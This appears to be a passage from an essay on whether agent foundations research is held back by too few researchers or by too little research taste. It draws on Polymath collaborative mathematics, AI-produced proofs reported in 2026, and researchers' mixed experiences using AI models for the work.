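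Agent foundations has a few dozen people, far fewer than that. It could double many times before this became a good reason to stop hiring.

### Many mathematicians on one problem

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could do mathematics together in public. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is roughly about tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. If you fill in any fixed share of the squares, you must complete a line once there are enough dimensions. Mathematicians had proved it in 1991 with advanced tools, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof. He and Michael Nielsen wrote in *Massively collaborative mathematics* (2009) that 27 people had essentially found such a proof after 37 days and about 800 comments. The group published under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

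Later Polymath projects show more clearly what the crowd contributed. In 2010, one took up the Erdős discrepancy problem, which asks whether every endless list of +1s and −1s must become badly unbalanced along some evenly spaced selection of its terms. The group made useful reductions and then stalled. In 2015, Terence Tao proved that the answer is yes, using one of those reductions, a new theorem by two other mathematicians and a suggestion from a reader of his blog.

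In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. A Polymath project reduced that bound to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that reduced it to 600, and a second Polymath project combined the approaches to reach 246.

In the work on primes, individuals came up with the new methods, and the group was very good at improving them. Everyone could see whether a suggestion lowered the bound, so they could divide the work without first agreeing on much else. Gowers also started with an exact theorem and an approach in mind. An agent foundations group usually has neither, so Polymath is better evidence about what happens after deconfusion than about how to speed deconfusion up. Polymath does suggest that a crowd could have helped with the Benford test, which was precise enough for a stranger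 to work on.

### AI systems as added labor

AI systems have now made proofs much easier to produce. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes several results from 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, and OpenAI then announced that a new model had solved ten more major open problems. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which retells a New York Times report, says that Reese Pathak, a statistician who visited ARC, said these systems solve in hours problems he had expected to work on for years.

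This is a new test of the rival explanations. If agent foundations mainly lacked labor, progress should now speed up sharply. If it lacked research taste, the field should produce many more proofs but about as many good definitions as before.

Logical induction gives a rough idea of how much time researchers could save if proofs took little work. About 25 months passed between the conversation about digits of π and the finished paper. Garrabrant's group spent about six of them searching for an algorithm to pass the Benford test, and he and his colleagues spent another six working out the full theory. An AI system that did both instantly would have cut the total to about 13 months, making the work nearly twice as fast. Even this estimate assumes that Garrabrant didn't need what he learned from the failed attempts.

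Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a proof can be checked, which gives AI systems a clear signal to learn from. Definitions can't be checked in this way. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems do not yet have the judgment of the best human researchers. *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* likewise names philosophical understanding and the quality of human-written specifications as central constraints on using AI for safety theory.

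Agent foundations researchers have reported little about using AI models, and their reports are mixed. In *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, an online discussion from 2026, a researcher who works with David Lorell said that they try to give an AI model a task about once a day. The researcher said it was most useful for finding known facts and could sometimes complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. It was almost always useless for anything novel, because its answers used relevant-sounding words but made no sense. Its coding help had recently become much better. When someone asked whether newer models had changed this, the answers were that it was too early to tell and that one person had noticed no significant difference but had hardly tested it. Models have improved quickly since, so these impressions may already be too pessimistic.

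Others use AI more heavily. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a study of games between a person's present and future selves, credits AI with substantial help on its mathematics. In *What comes with cheap math?*, the author has a set of AI-assisted results but will not publish them before rewriting them personally, to be sure of understanding them. The author expected a rough draft to take at least a couple more weeks, called the new constraint "care, or taste, or discernment", and considered releasing the raw material so that others could join in. In this case, at least, AI produced results faster than the researcher could understand them.

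Research problems are also becoming easier to produce. A mathematician in the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* had used Claude and GPT to generate more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety, organized into eight research agendas. Someone still has to decide which ones matter. If AI systems also write the solutions, even a tiny field could have more papers than its members can read, as Chu and Evans found in very large fields.

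Mathematicians have a milder version of the same concern. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 of them in July. Many were optimistic about their own work, and a fair number had found AI helpful in limited ways, but they objected to the idea that solving every open problem would finish mathematics. In October, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends and called further blind optimization for it "actively harmful". In agent foundations, the broader end is an idea clear enough for people to use when building AI, so a correct proof that nobody understands is worth even less there.

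Resolution plans to give people with good taste far more AI labor to direct, much as universities give successful professors larger laboratories. It warns that when work depends on taste, some mistakes will be very hard to catch. Resolution has hired for this field after all. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists the members as himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to work on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory, and to recruit more experienced researchers before junior ones. They joined partly to use AI to speed up the research, though Gillen says it is not clear how much it will help.
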